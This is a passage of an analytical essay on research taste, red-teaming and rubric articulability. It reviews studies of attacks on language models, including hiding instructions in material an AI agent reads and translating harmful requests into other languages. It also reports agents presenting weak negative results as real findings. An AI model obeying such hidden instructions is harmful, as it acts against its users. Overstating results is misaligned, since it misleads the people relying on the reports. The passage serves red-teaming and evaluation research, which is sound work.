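Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can clear up problems like these. The largest categories were more stubborn. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. (The rest were about how far a proposal answered its prompt, or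 fit no category.)

In one discussion, a researcher defended a simple project to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model as a natural first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Each understood the other's reason and kept their own ranking, so more careful reading would not have settled their disagreement.

One worry about such discussions is that people simply give way to a confident colleague. That would make partners agree more with each other, but it wouldn't by itself make them agree more with two people who weren't in the conversation. So conformity is a poor explanation of the 68%. (It could still play a part if both pairs deferred to the same fashionable view.)

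I think selection is the more serious alternative. The table gives some reason to suspect it, since agreement with outsiders across all confidence levels combined didn't rise after discussion. People have reason to lower their confidence when a partner raises a good objection and to raise it when a partner agrees. "Strong confidence" would then come to mark proposals that two people already saw the same way, and a third person is more likely to see those the same way too. Discussion would have helped the researchers know which of their judgments to trust without improving the judgments.

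Baig and colleagues tried to rule this out by averaging the partners' original scores instead of letting them talk. Averaging gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% for strong-confidence judgments before discussion, so they concluded that discussion adds something new. But the averaging test used pairs on which a researcher was confident before discussion, while the 68% comes from pairs on which a researcher was confident afterwards. A fairer test, which the existing data should allow, would look at the original scores for the second group of pairs. If agreement on those pairs was already 68%, discussion only identified them, and if it was lower, discussion changed researchers' minds in a useful direction.

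The rise from 59% to 68% could also easily be due to chance, because it is based on only about 70 comparisons before discussion and 60 after. About half of the later comparisons come from one researcher, R1, who agreed with outsiders 59% of the time over all original preferences and 62% after discussion and filtering. The other six researchers who reported strong confidence averaged about 75% agreement, on 28 comparisons in total.

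Baig and colleagues also collected ratings from four of the researchers on 24 more prompts. They left these ratings out of the benchmark and consider them lower in quality because the researchers agreed much less. Agreement may have been lower because the proposals came from a slightly different process. But it could also have been lower because the method works less well than the first batch suggested, in which case leaving the ratings out makes the method look more dependable than it is.

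### What the filters select

The filters select easy pairs by design, because Baig and colleagues wanted pairs with a clear winner. The 45 prompts allow 135 comparisons between proposals for the same prompt, but the benchmark includes only 18 of them. Its other 74 pairs compare proposals for different prompts. The 77% is therefore how often researchers agree in clear cases. The 49% to 53% in the table is a better guide to an ordinary choice among three answers to one question.

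Easy pairs are still useful for testing models, because a model that can't recognise a clear winner is unlikely to do better on close calls. A model that passes this test might still have poor judgment on close calls, where judgment matters most.

A bigger concern is that two researchers supplied most of the labels that survive the filters. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 and R3 supplied 27, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches their preferences. Other researchers agreed with most of R1's and R3's labels, but on 16 pairs most of the outside comparisons went against the label.

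Noisy judges can also make AI work look better than it is. In a side study without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared proposals by Opus 4.6 with paraphrased human ones and preferred each about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split doesn't show that the proposals were equally good. Judges who choose at random would produce the same result however good the human proposals were.

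### How the models did

In August 2026 Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 did best with 60%, Kimi K3 scored 59%, and the lowest score was 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the expected best score would have been about 60%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more time to reason. On pairs from different prompts it scored 69% when it could see the prompts, but on the 18 pairs from the same prompt it scored only 31%. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but models often did so anyway when both proposals answered the same one. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

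The gap between 60% and 77% is between a model working alone and researchers who had discussed each prompt with a colleague. When Baig and colleagues applied the same confidence and score filters to the scores from before discussion, researchers agreed with outsiders on 59% of comparisons across prompts and 46% within them. These aren't the same pairs as in the benchmark, so they don't show that Fable 5 matches a researcher working alone, but they suggest that such a researcher would score well below 77%.

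Models that did well on other tasks were not reliably better at choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, yet the two models scored 51% and 48%. A test with 92 pairs could miss a modest advantage. But if general ability makes little difference, either models can gain it without gaining this kind of judgment, or the labels reflect something other than the quality of the proposals.

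Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance (correlations of .56 to .83), but the researchers' labels correlated only weakly with those ratings (.07 to .23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel. The models may be bad at recognising importance, or the researchers may be too fond of novelty, but we can't tell which from agreement scores.

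### Checking taste against outcomes

The most direct way to check these choices would be to carry out both proposals in each pair. Twenty pairs would require 40 four-month projects, and someone would still have to judge whether the findings mattered. Researchers have therefore looked for outcomes that take less work to measure.

*TastyBench* (2025) ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. A language model reads summaries without the results, picks which of two projects to pursue, and is scored on how well its choices reproduce the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, though these models are now about a year old.

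Citations are at least independent of the judge's opinion, but they also reflect the authors' fame and access to computing power. Every paper in TastyBench had been published and had at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a judge would recognise a project that was going to fail. TASTE has human judges but no data on outcomes, and nobody has measured how well people do on TastyBench, so neither can show whether experienced researchers pick better projects.

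In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This tests whether models anticipate what researchers will do, which is valuable only to the extent that researchers choose well.

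Evaluators can use a much firmer outcome measure once someone has chosen the research problem. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research task and a separate coding agent runs them. *TasteVal* measures how much computing power the model needs to reach a given score. A model that matches a human expert with half the computation has twice the expert's "experimental taste". Claude Opus 5.5 showed 2.3 times the experimental taste of the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

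Models can beat experts at choosing experiments and still look very poor at choosing projects. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. The split may be real, since developers can train a model much more easily on experiments that produce a score than on the choice of a question. But the evidence that models choose questions badly is less reliable than the evidence that they choose experiments well, because it is harder to say what a good question is.

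### Authors who judge work on their own question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors, who already knew a great deal about the outcome of the research, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

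The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made or picked by hand, and they presented weak negative results as real findings.

These authors had spent months on the same question and had seen how their own experiments turned out, which is much better preparation than six minutes with a proposal. But they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but think the papers were too poor for it to matter. The agents' records support this view. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same problems as the authors.

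Blind review would have removed the bias but introduced a lot of noise. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, when one committee rejected a paper, the other had a 14.9% chance of accepting it. At that rate, a developer who submitted ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could then announce only the acceptances.

The agents' initial plans closely resembled the authors' own, so a judge who saw only those plans might well have approved them. The problems came later, when the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Even perfect judgment of proposals would therefore leave much of a project's success unexplained.

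A fellowship could learn something about its judges at moderate cost by setting aside a few places for proposals drawn at random from those they had rejected. Reviewers who didn't know which projects the judges had originally chosen would grade all the results. With a handful of projects a year, the evidence would build up slowly, but it would include the now-missing outcomes of ideas that experienced researchers turned down.

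## Red-teamers who look for failures and judge them

A red-teamer deliberately tries to make an AI system fail so that its developer can record and fix the failure. Red-teamers often learn in seconds whether an attempt worked, while people who choose between research proposals may wait years to learn whether they chose well. For example, a red-teamer who tries to get an AI agent to send a private file to a stranger can see whether the agent sends it. But someone also has to decide how serious the failure is, and the agent's response isn't enough to determine that. Finding failures and judging their severity are separate skills, although the same person often does both.

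Finding failures meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition much better than judging their severity does. Testers get quick, usually clear feedback and can make many attempts in a day. Regularity is less certain, because developers keep changing their models and a trick that works one month may fail the next. Reviewers who rate severity get almost no feedback. If they call an answer "very harmful", they don't learn whether anybody would have acted on it, because the point of testing is to fix the failure before that can happen. Even when outcomes are known, they may not help much. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

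How well a tester who finds a failure can judge it depends on the kind of failure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from testing more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, and their severity is easy to assess. Harmful content is harder to assess because a tester who gets one harmful answer may not know how often the same prompt would produce it, why the prompt worked, or whether other people would consider the answer harmful.

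Some failures don't show up in any single response. To test an image generator for gender bias, the Microsoft team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a female secretary doesn't prove bias, so the tester can't confirm this kind of failure instantly, as a security tester can.

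### How red-teamers describe their work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The interviewees included security professionals, researchers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers also asked them to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud, because people may do things they wouldn't think to mention.

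Many interviewees relied on intuition. One said that much of the work was "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work." Others compared the work to magic or alchemy, in which people mix ingredients without knowing why the mixture does anything. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what their tools do.

Even so, Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Like the chick sexers, the red-teamers could put much of their skill into words when asked. But a tester with a list of techniques still has to decide which one to try next, and the researchers note that specific techniques go out of date sooner than the general strategies behind them.

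The interviews can't show whose intuitions were good, because the researchers recruited people who were active in online discussions and didn't compare their success rates. There is some reason to doubt those intuitions, since most interviewees kept no structured record of their prompts and the results, although many thought they should. Quick feedback is less useful to someone who remembers the successes and forgets the failed attempts. Interviewees also defined success differently. The professionals wanted to find ways a model could fail, while hobbyists often just wanted it to obey.

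Microsoft's team works more systematically, starting from the harm a product could cause and working backwards to the ways someone might cause it. Its testers found that simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. They brought in experts when they could not assess an answer on a specialised subject such as medicine or weapons.

### Whether an attack succeeded

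Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether people agree on how well an attack succeeded. 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, in which they chatted with a model, tried to make it say something harmful, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. For 1,000 of these conversations, three other people rated the attacker's success on the same scale.

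Kappa among the four raters was .32. It rose to .49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to .55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The second increase is small but suggests attackers judge their own success a little differently from outsiders. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, which probably lowered agreement. They were also unsure whether the crowdworkers knew enough, about chemistry for example, to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

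The conclusions also depended on the measure. The attackers' own ratings did not clearly indicate that larger models were easier or harder to attack, but scores from a model trained to recognise harmful answers indicated that systems trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. That training had rewarded the systems for good scores from the same kind of model, so the scores may overstate how hard they are to attack.

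Researchers now leave most of these verdicts to software. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Researchers often used the definition that came with a borrowed classifier or grading prompt.

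Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks.

One evaluator put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. A researcher could therefore have found either model safer, depending on the evaluator. The human annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The evaluators disagreed partly because the one that rated Llama 3 worse mistakenly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

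Other disagreements came from two different definitions of success. Some evaluators count any response that isn't a refusal, and others require plausible harm. A fake news story too absurd for anyone to believe would meet the first standard but probably not the second. The human annotator, the paper's first author, required plausible harm for fake news but counted any step-by-step answer about weapons. These labels are a reasonable reference point, but another annotator might have drawn the line elsewhere.

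### How ratings vary with the rater

For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about moderately to highly harmful prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature documents in self-harm incidents. This question could come from a researcher, a worried parent or someone at risk, and raters have to guess which from the prompt alone.

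Wording also affects the ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that prompts from this dataset with the same dangerous content but different wording received ratings up to 100 points apart. The typical gap could be much smaller, and a careless click could have produced the largest one. But the paper's explanation is plausible: people who don't know enough about nuclear reactors or hacking to judge the danger may react to alarming words instead.

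Raters' backgrounds seem to make a smaller difference than one might expect. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate 1,000 AI-generated images. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women tended to give higher scores than men. The chance that a woman's score was higher than a man's was 55%, where 50% means no difference. The corresponding figure for Black and White raters was 57%. Both gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

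Overall reliability was only .24. It would be higher for ordinary images, because red-teamers had submitted all of these as unsafe and the researchers favoured the ones that had split earlier raters. Raters from the same group didn't agree much more with each other than with outsiders. Young Black raters, one of the most cohesive groups, agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with outsiders was around .24, their agreement with each other was only about .33. A developer who recruits a more varied panel will hear from people who see more harm in some images, but most of the disagreement will still be within groups.

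Expertise can help when the question is specific enough. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), board-certified physicians rated possible actions in medical cases on a nine-point scale, with instructions to consider only medical harm to the patient. At least two of the three physicians on each case were specialists. Their 12,747 ratings showed 84% perfect or near-perfect agreement. This figure doesn't correct for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with the low reliability of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who judged chatbot responses. Still, a physician can probably judge the risk of a particular treatment for a particular patient more consistently than the effect of a chatbot response on a stranger.

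### People and automated attackers

Automated red-teaming uses software, often another language model, to write attacks and improve them after each response. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues at the security firm Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic exploration. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who worked by hand succeeded less often, but their successful attempts were about five times faster.

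The higher success rate of automated attacks may be partly due to the people who used them. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues compared an automated search with a public competition. Attackers had to hide instructions in material that an AI agent would read, to make it do something its user hadn't asked for. More than 500 people took part, and 29 of their scenarios were also attempted by the search. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%.

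Much of that difference may come from the number of people. If 100 people each had an independent 3% chance of success in a scenario, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have helped it considerably. So the result supports using many attackers at least as strongly as it supports using human ones. Both comparisons date from 2025, and an automated attacker built on a current model would probably do better.

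The automated search went through many disguises and formats, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. An attacker optimized for a high score will also find the grader's mistakes, not just the model's, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand.

Automation's clearest advantages are speed and repetition. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's automated attackers can generate thousands of informative examples an hour. This makes it possible to estimate how often a failure occurs, which a person can't do by trying a prompt twice. But Gemini models both write these attacks and judge the results, so both stages could miss a kind of harm that the models don't recognise.

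Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation is better at searching a fixed list of harms but can't notice what is missing from the list. Similarly, cryptographers tested the mathematics behind bank security, but a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and human procedures.

Gaikwad also gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests from a standard English test. None produced an unsafe response in English, but translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe responses in 375 attempts. No native speakers checked the results. Microsoft's testers found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, so the problem may be worse in languages with less training data.

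I think this experiment supports a narrower claim than Gaikwad's. Once someone had thought of trying other languages, software could do the rest, translating the requests and judging the responses. The requests also came from the existing list and didn't reveal a new kind of harm. People seem most useful here for deciding where to look, which fits Microsoft's account of using human testers to define new categories of harm and software to test for them widely.

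### What a count of failures measures

The number of failures in a report depends on the model, but also on who tested it and who judged the results. A simple version is:

expected count = failures present × chance of finding each × chance of counting each one found

Suppose a model has 100 failures, of which a skilled tester finds 30 and a novice finds 10. If the judge counts every failure found, the model appears to have 30 failures when the skilled tester examines it and 10 when the novice does. A developer who used the skilled tester before a safety update and the novice afterwards would see the count fall by two-thirds even if the update did nothing.

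Testers can differ greatly. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 of the 324 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some were much better than others at getting harmful answers. Some workers, who were paid for each set of conversations, reused one template with different words filled in. In a simple count, these near-copies would appear as separate attacks. The researchers assigned workers to models at random, which makes comparisons between models fairer, and their main results held up when they adjusted for differences between workers.

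In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the success rate per attempt was a poor measure of a defence. The rate was 9.3% for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and it rose to 23.8% when the organisers added a filter meant to detect hidden instructions. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More skilled people may have attempted the defended version, or people with a working attack may have kept submitting variations of it, since the organisers paid a prize for the shortest one.

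*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. To compare two models, a developer should at least give both to comparable testers, with the same time, incentives and definition of success.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

A count also leaves out whatever the testers missed. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. An organiser can estimate the number of missed failures in the same way, by having two red-teamers test a model separately and seeing how many failures both find.

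Suppose Ana finds 20 failures and Ben finds 15, of which Ana has also found 10. Ana has therefore found two-thirds of Ben's failures. If Ben's failures are a fair sample of all those in the model, Ana has probably found about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. The general formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is:

estimated total = (found by Ana × found by Ben) / found by both

Here that gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 failures. Ana and Ben have found 25 different failures between them, so about 5 remain.

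With numbers this small, luck can change the estimate a lot. If the overlap had been 8, the estimate would have been 37.5, with between 10 and 11 failures unfound. A common correction for small counts, due to Chapman, adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result. For the original example it gives 29.5, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 23 to 36. Since Ana and Ben have already found 25, anywhere from none to about 11 could remain.

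*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete records of what AI agents have done, and cites earlier uses in software inspection and in security audits by language models. For red-teaming, it requires several assumptions:

- The failures stay the same. If the developer fixes Ana's failures before Ben starts, Ben can't find them again. The overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.
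- The organiser can tell when two reports describe the same failure. Counting two wordings of one trick as separate failures also makes the estimate too high.
- The reported failures are real. If Ben is too ready to call things harmful, few of his false alarms will match Ana's reports, which again inflates the estimate. Poor judgments of harm can therefore spoil an estimate of how many failures remain.
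- The testers work independently, and all failures are equally easy to find.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the model actually has 30 failures, but Ana and Ben read the same forums and try the same tricks, so 13 of Ben's 15 failures are also on Ana's list. The estimate falls to 23. Ana and Ben have found 22, so the search looks almost complete even though 8 failures remain.

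Testers don't have to talk to each other for this to happen. A model might have 20 easy failures, each of which a tester has an 80% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each tester finds 16 easy failures and 4 hard ones, and the two lists share 13. The formula gives a total of about 31. The testers have found 27 between them, which would leave about 4, but 73 remain. The estimate is too low because both testers found mainly the easy failures, even though they worked independently.

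Real red-teamers probably think alike. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described the community as perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who borrowed and developed each other's ideas, and even professionals relied on Twitter to build their collections of tools. Language models are trained on text from the internet, so an automated attacker may be able to use many of the same tricks. Even a large group can miss some kinds of attack. The 38,961 attacks collected by Ganguli and colleagues included no attempts to get harmful computer code, and Anthropic's staff found a successful kind of attack that was absent from the crowdworkers' data.

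The estimate is therefore safer to treat as a rough minimum when testers have similar backgrounds. Choosing testers with different training and languages should make their lists more independent. But if they specialise in different kinds of failure, their lists may overlap too little, making the estimate too high. With three or more testers, statisticians can model some of the dependence between lists. Even then, comparing lists cannot reveal a kind of failure that none of the testers would have recognised.

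## How much of a judgment can be written down as criteria

Anyone who writes a rubric, a detection guidebook or a list of attack techniques assumes that words can convey a useful part of an expert's judgment. Results have been mixed. One instruction sheet taught novices much of what chick sexers saw in photographs, while the guidebook for spotting AI text helped GPT-4o only a little. The largest attempt to measure how much written criteria can capture is *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, which Alexander Spangher and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Toronto published in October 2026.

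### Three predictors of the same verdict

Spangher and colleagues collected existing verdicts rather than asking people for new ratings. The verdicts cover code, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. Some came from gatekeepers, who accept or reject each item, as a conference does with papers. Others came from expert curators, who pick a few items from a large pool for a prize or a homepage, or from crowds, who vote, follow or cite. The collection contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, though about 300 million of the judgments exist only as totals of votes and clicks. They turned the collection into 42 tasks in which a model has to predict a verdict from the text.

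For 28 of the tasks they could compare three predictors:

- The program model uses only checks that a computer can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- The criteria model adds written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. An automated judge scores each text on each criterion, and the model learns how much weight each score deserves.
- The full model is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained directly on the texts and verdicts. It can use anything in the text that helps, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

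The researchers measured each predictor by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one text that people rewarded and one that they didn't, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the rewarded text the higher score, so guessing gives .5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The two quantities of interest are:

articulability gap = AUC of full model − AUC of criteria model

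articulated share = (AUC of criteria model − .5) / (AUC of full model − .5)

One task is to tell heavily upvoted stories from the rest on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories. The program model has an AUC of .609, the criteria model .665 and the full model .792. The articulability gap is the difference between the last two, .127. Guessing has an AUC of .5, so the criteria model improves on it by .165 and the full model by .292. The articulated share is the ratio of these improvements, 57%.

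The share is a proportion of what the full model can predict, which is less than everything that influenced the votes. Measured against perfect prediction, the criteria's share would be only a third (.165 out of .5). But no model could predict the votes perfectly from the text, because they also depend on luck and on when the author posted the story.

### Which verdicts fit into criteria

The share of a judgment articulated as criteria was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share varied more widely between individual tasks.

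| Verdict to predict | Program model | Criteria model | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: the asker accepts an answer | .591 | .632 | .644 | 92% |
| Law: a US agency responds to a public comment | .711 | .791 | .832 | 88% |
| Journalism: a story makes the BBC's most-read list | .672 | .778 | .823 | 86% |
| Humour: a joke gets many upvotes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
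| Code: maintainers merge a proposed change | .550 | .638 | .692 | 72% |
| Academia: a paper is highly cited for its venue and year | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Creative writing: a story gets many upvotes | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |

In journalism alone, the figures range from 68% for engagement with news tweets to 95% for homepage placement. Even in mathematics, people judge answers on more than correctness. Automatic correctness checks predicted which answer the asker would accept with an AUC of at most .55.

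Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to articulate. Two of the strongest criteria for jokes were "virality/shareability" and "misdirection/reveal". Misdirection is a recognisable comic technique, but shareability comes close to restating the question. A person checking whether a joke is shareable would still need a sense of what people share, which the automated judge presumably learned from its training text. Some of the 85% therefore comes from the automated judge's own tacit skill. The researchers similarly describe articulability as relative to the judge.

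Expert curation was the most articulable kind of verdict and community voting the least, a difference that chance would rarely produce across the 28 tasks (p = .011). One possible reason is that curators have to defend their choices, which favours criteria they can state. But curators' choices were also the hardest to predict by any method, so criteria can capture a high share of what is predictable and still explain little of the choices. For the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual selection of very short fiction, the criteria model scored .605, slightly above the full model's .593. The guest editors' taste may fit into a rubric, or the full model may have failed to learn that taste from only 1,568 stories.

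More data would probably lower some of the articulated shares. For story upvotes and for bounty awards on two question-and-answer sites, the full model's AUC rose by about .03 each time the training data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. In older runs on mathematics answers, legal outcomes and press releases, it levelled off with 30–60% of the data. For the bounty awards, criteria accounted for most, but not all, of the gain, so the researchers treat their articulated shares as upper bounds.

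### Checks on the gap

A gap could appear simply because there were too few criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to propose criteria and also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written for rubrics, professional guides and online communities. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from .607 to .665, and the curve was flattening towards .668.

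They also put a limit on the value of criteria that nobody had proposed, using a relative of the capture-recapture method. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a share μ of the criteria proposed in that round were new, then

value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

With a gain of .006 and 40% new criteria, further searching could add at most .004. The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. When the researchers cut off earlier searches partway and checked what the later rounds had added, the limit held all 30 times. But the limit is sometimes too loose to be useful. For the BBC's most-read list, the missing criteria could add .065, more than the whole gap of .045.

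No domain experts wrote rubrics for this study, so the results show the limits only of automatic searches and existing criteria. A rubric written by someone who knows the field well might do better.

The gap could also arise because the automated judge applied good criteria badly. Better prompts would have added at most .05 to the criteria model's AUC, and an ideal judge at most about .03, by the researchers' extrapolation. Gains of that size are too small to close the gap for stories, but they could matter a great deal for the mathematics, law and journalism tasks in the table, where the gaps are all below .05. Other ways of combining the criteria scores made no difference.

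Spurious cues are the most serious problem. The full model can improve its predictions by using features unrelated to quality, such as an answer's position on the page or a press release's standard wording. For stories, the researchers identified 70 such cues and subtracted their influence, which lowered the full model's AUC from .792 to .737. That is still well above the criteria model's .665, but the articulated share rises from 57% to 70%.

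They did the same for 13 tasks in all, and the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three: story upvotes, citations and, by a negligible .005, one task about public comments. The correction is severe because it also removes real quality that happens to go along with a cue; a longer story, for instance, may also be better. The other ten results therefore weaken the case for a gap in those tasks considerably, but don't refute it.

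For conference acceptance, the suspect cues, which included unidiomatic English and a link to a code repository in the abstract, predicted decisions better than the criteria did (.690 against .668). It is debatable whether these cues are spurious. Reviewers may mark a paper down for clumsy English, in which case that cue is part of how they judge, even if it shouldn't be and none of them would put it in a rubric.

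### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues say "gap" and don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out some other explanations but haven't shown that what remains is knowledge a person holds and can't express. Their appendices contain good reasons for this caution.

Part of the gap can come from communities that disagree with each other. In predicting which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums for long-form writing and discussion, a single criteria model for all four had an AUC of .606, against .889 for the full model, an articulated share of 27%. Fitting the same criteria separately to each forum raised the AUC to between .696 and .837. Each forum's moderators had a fairly articulable standard, but the pooled model could not reflect their differences because it used the same weights for all four. Separate models for subfields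 did not help in eight other tasks, including story upvotes, so disagreement between communities does not explain every gap.

For citations, however, the researchers closed 46% of the gap by giving the criteria model a crude memory of the field, namely how well the most similar earlier papers in the training data had done. Much of what the criteria lacked was apparently information about which topics were attracting citations. A well-read researcher could tell you a lot of this, but it would make a very long rubric and would soon be out of date.

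The researchers also found larger gaps where more people took part in a judgment (a correlation of .46), and connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but the link is loose. The number of people largely reflects whether the judges were curators, gatekeepers or crowds, and for upvotes and citations it is practically the verdict itself. A crowd of people with different but explicable tastes could produce the same pattern. Text length could also produce it, since among six community-vote tasks, longer texts had larger gaps, from jokes of about fifteen words to stories of six hundred.

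The judgment of stories is the best candidate for one that is hard to write down as criteria. The gap between the criteria model and the full model remained after removing spurious cues and using a separate model for each genre, and a memory of similar stories closed only 12% of it. A comparison of AI-generated stories suggests what the criteria miss. The criteria model gave higher scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top story out of 22 was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue, and each model ranked the other's top story around tenth.

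People can put these qualities into words. Two readers who looked at texts with large gaps pointed to clear writing, a twist at the end or a new idea. But none of the researchers' attempts to turn such observations into criteria closed more than .025 of the gap. A criterion like "has a distinctive voice" helps only a judge who can already recognize one. Written rules have the same limit when people apply them. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced their disagreement, but adding rules did not.

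The gap matters when someone uses criteria to choose a text. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had picked from a group of texts, the full model ranked the human choice first more often than the criteria model did. When the two models ranked different texts first, the full model's top text was the human choice 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's for stories, and 4.4 times as often for citations.

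### Getting criteria from experts

The obvious alternative to an automatic search is to ask the experts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' own accounts help a model imitate them. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored AI-generated business proposals on six scales, such as technical validity and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they assigned scores and why they would give particular scores to some examples.

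The researchers used a few of each expert's scores, together with the questionnaire, to edit Llama-3.1-8B to score as that expert did. With only the expert's background added, the model gave the expert's exact score about 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The average fall was about three percentage points. Adding reasons for particular scores didn't help either.

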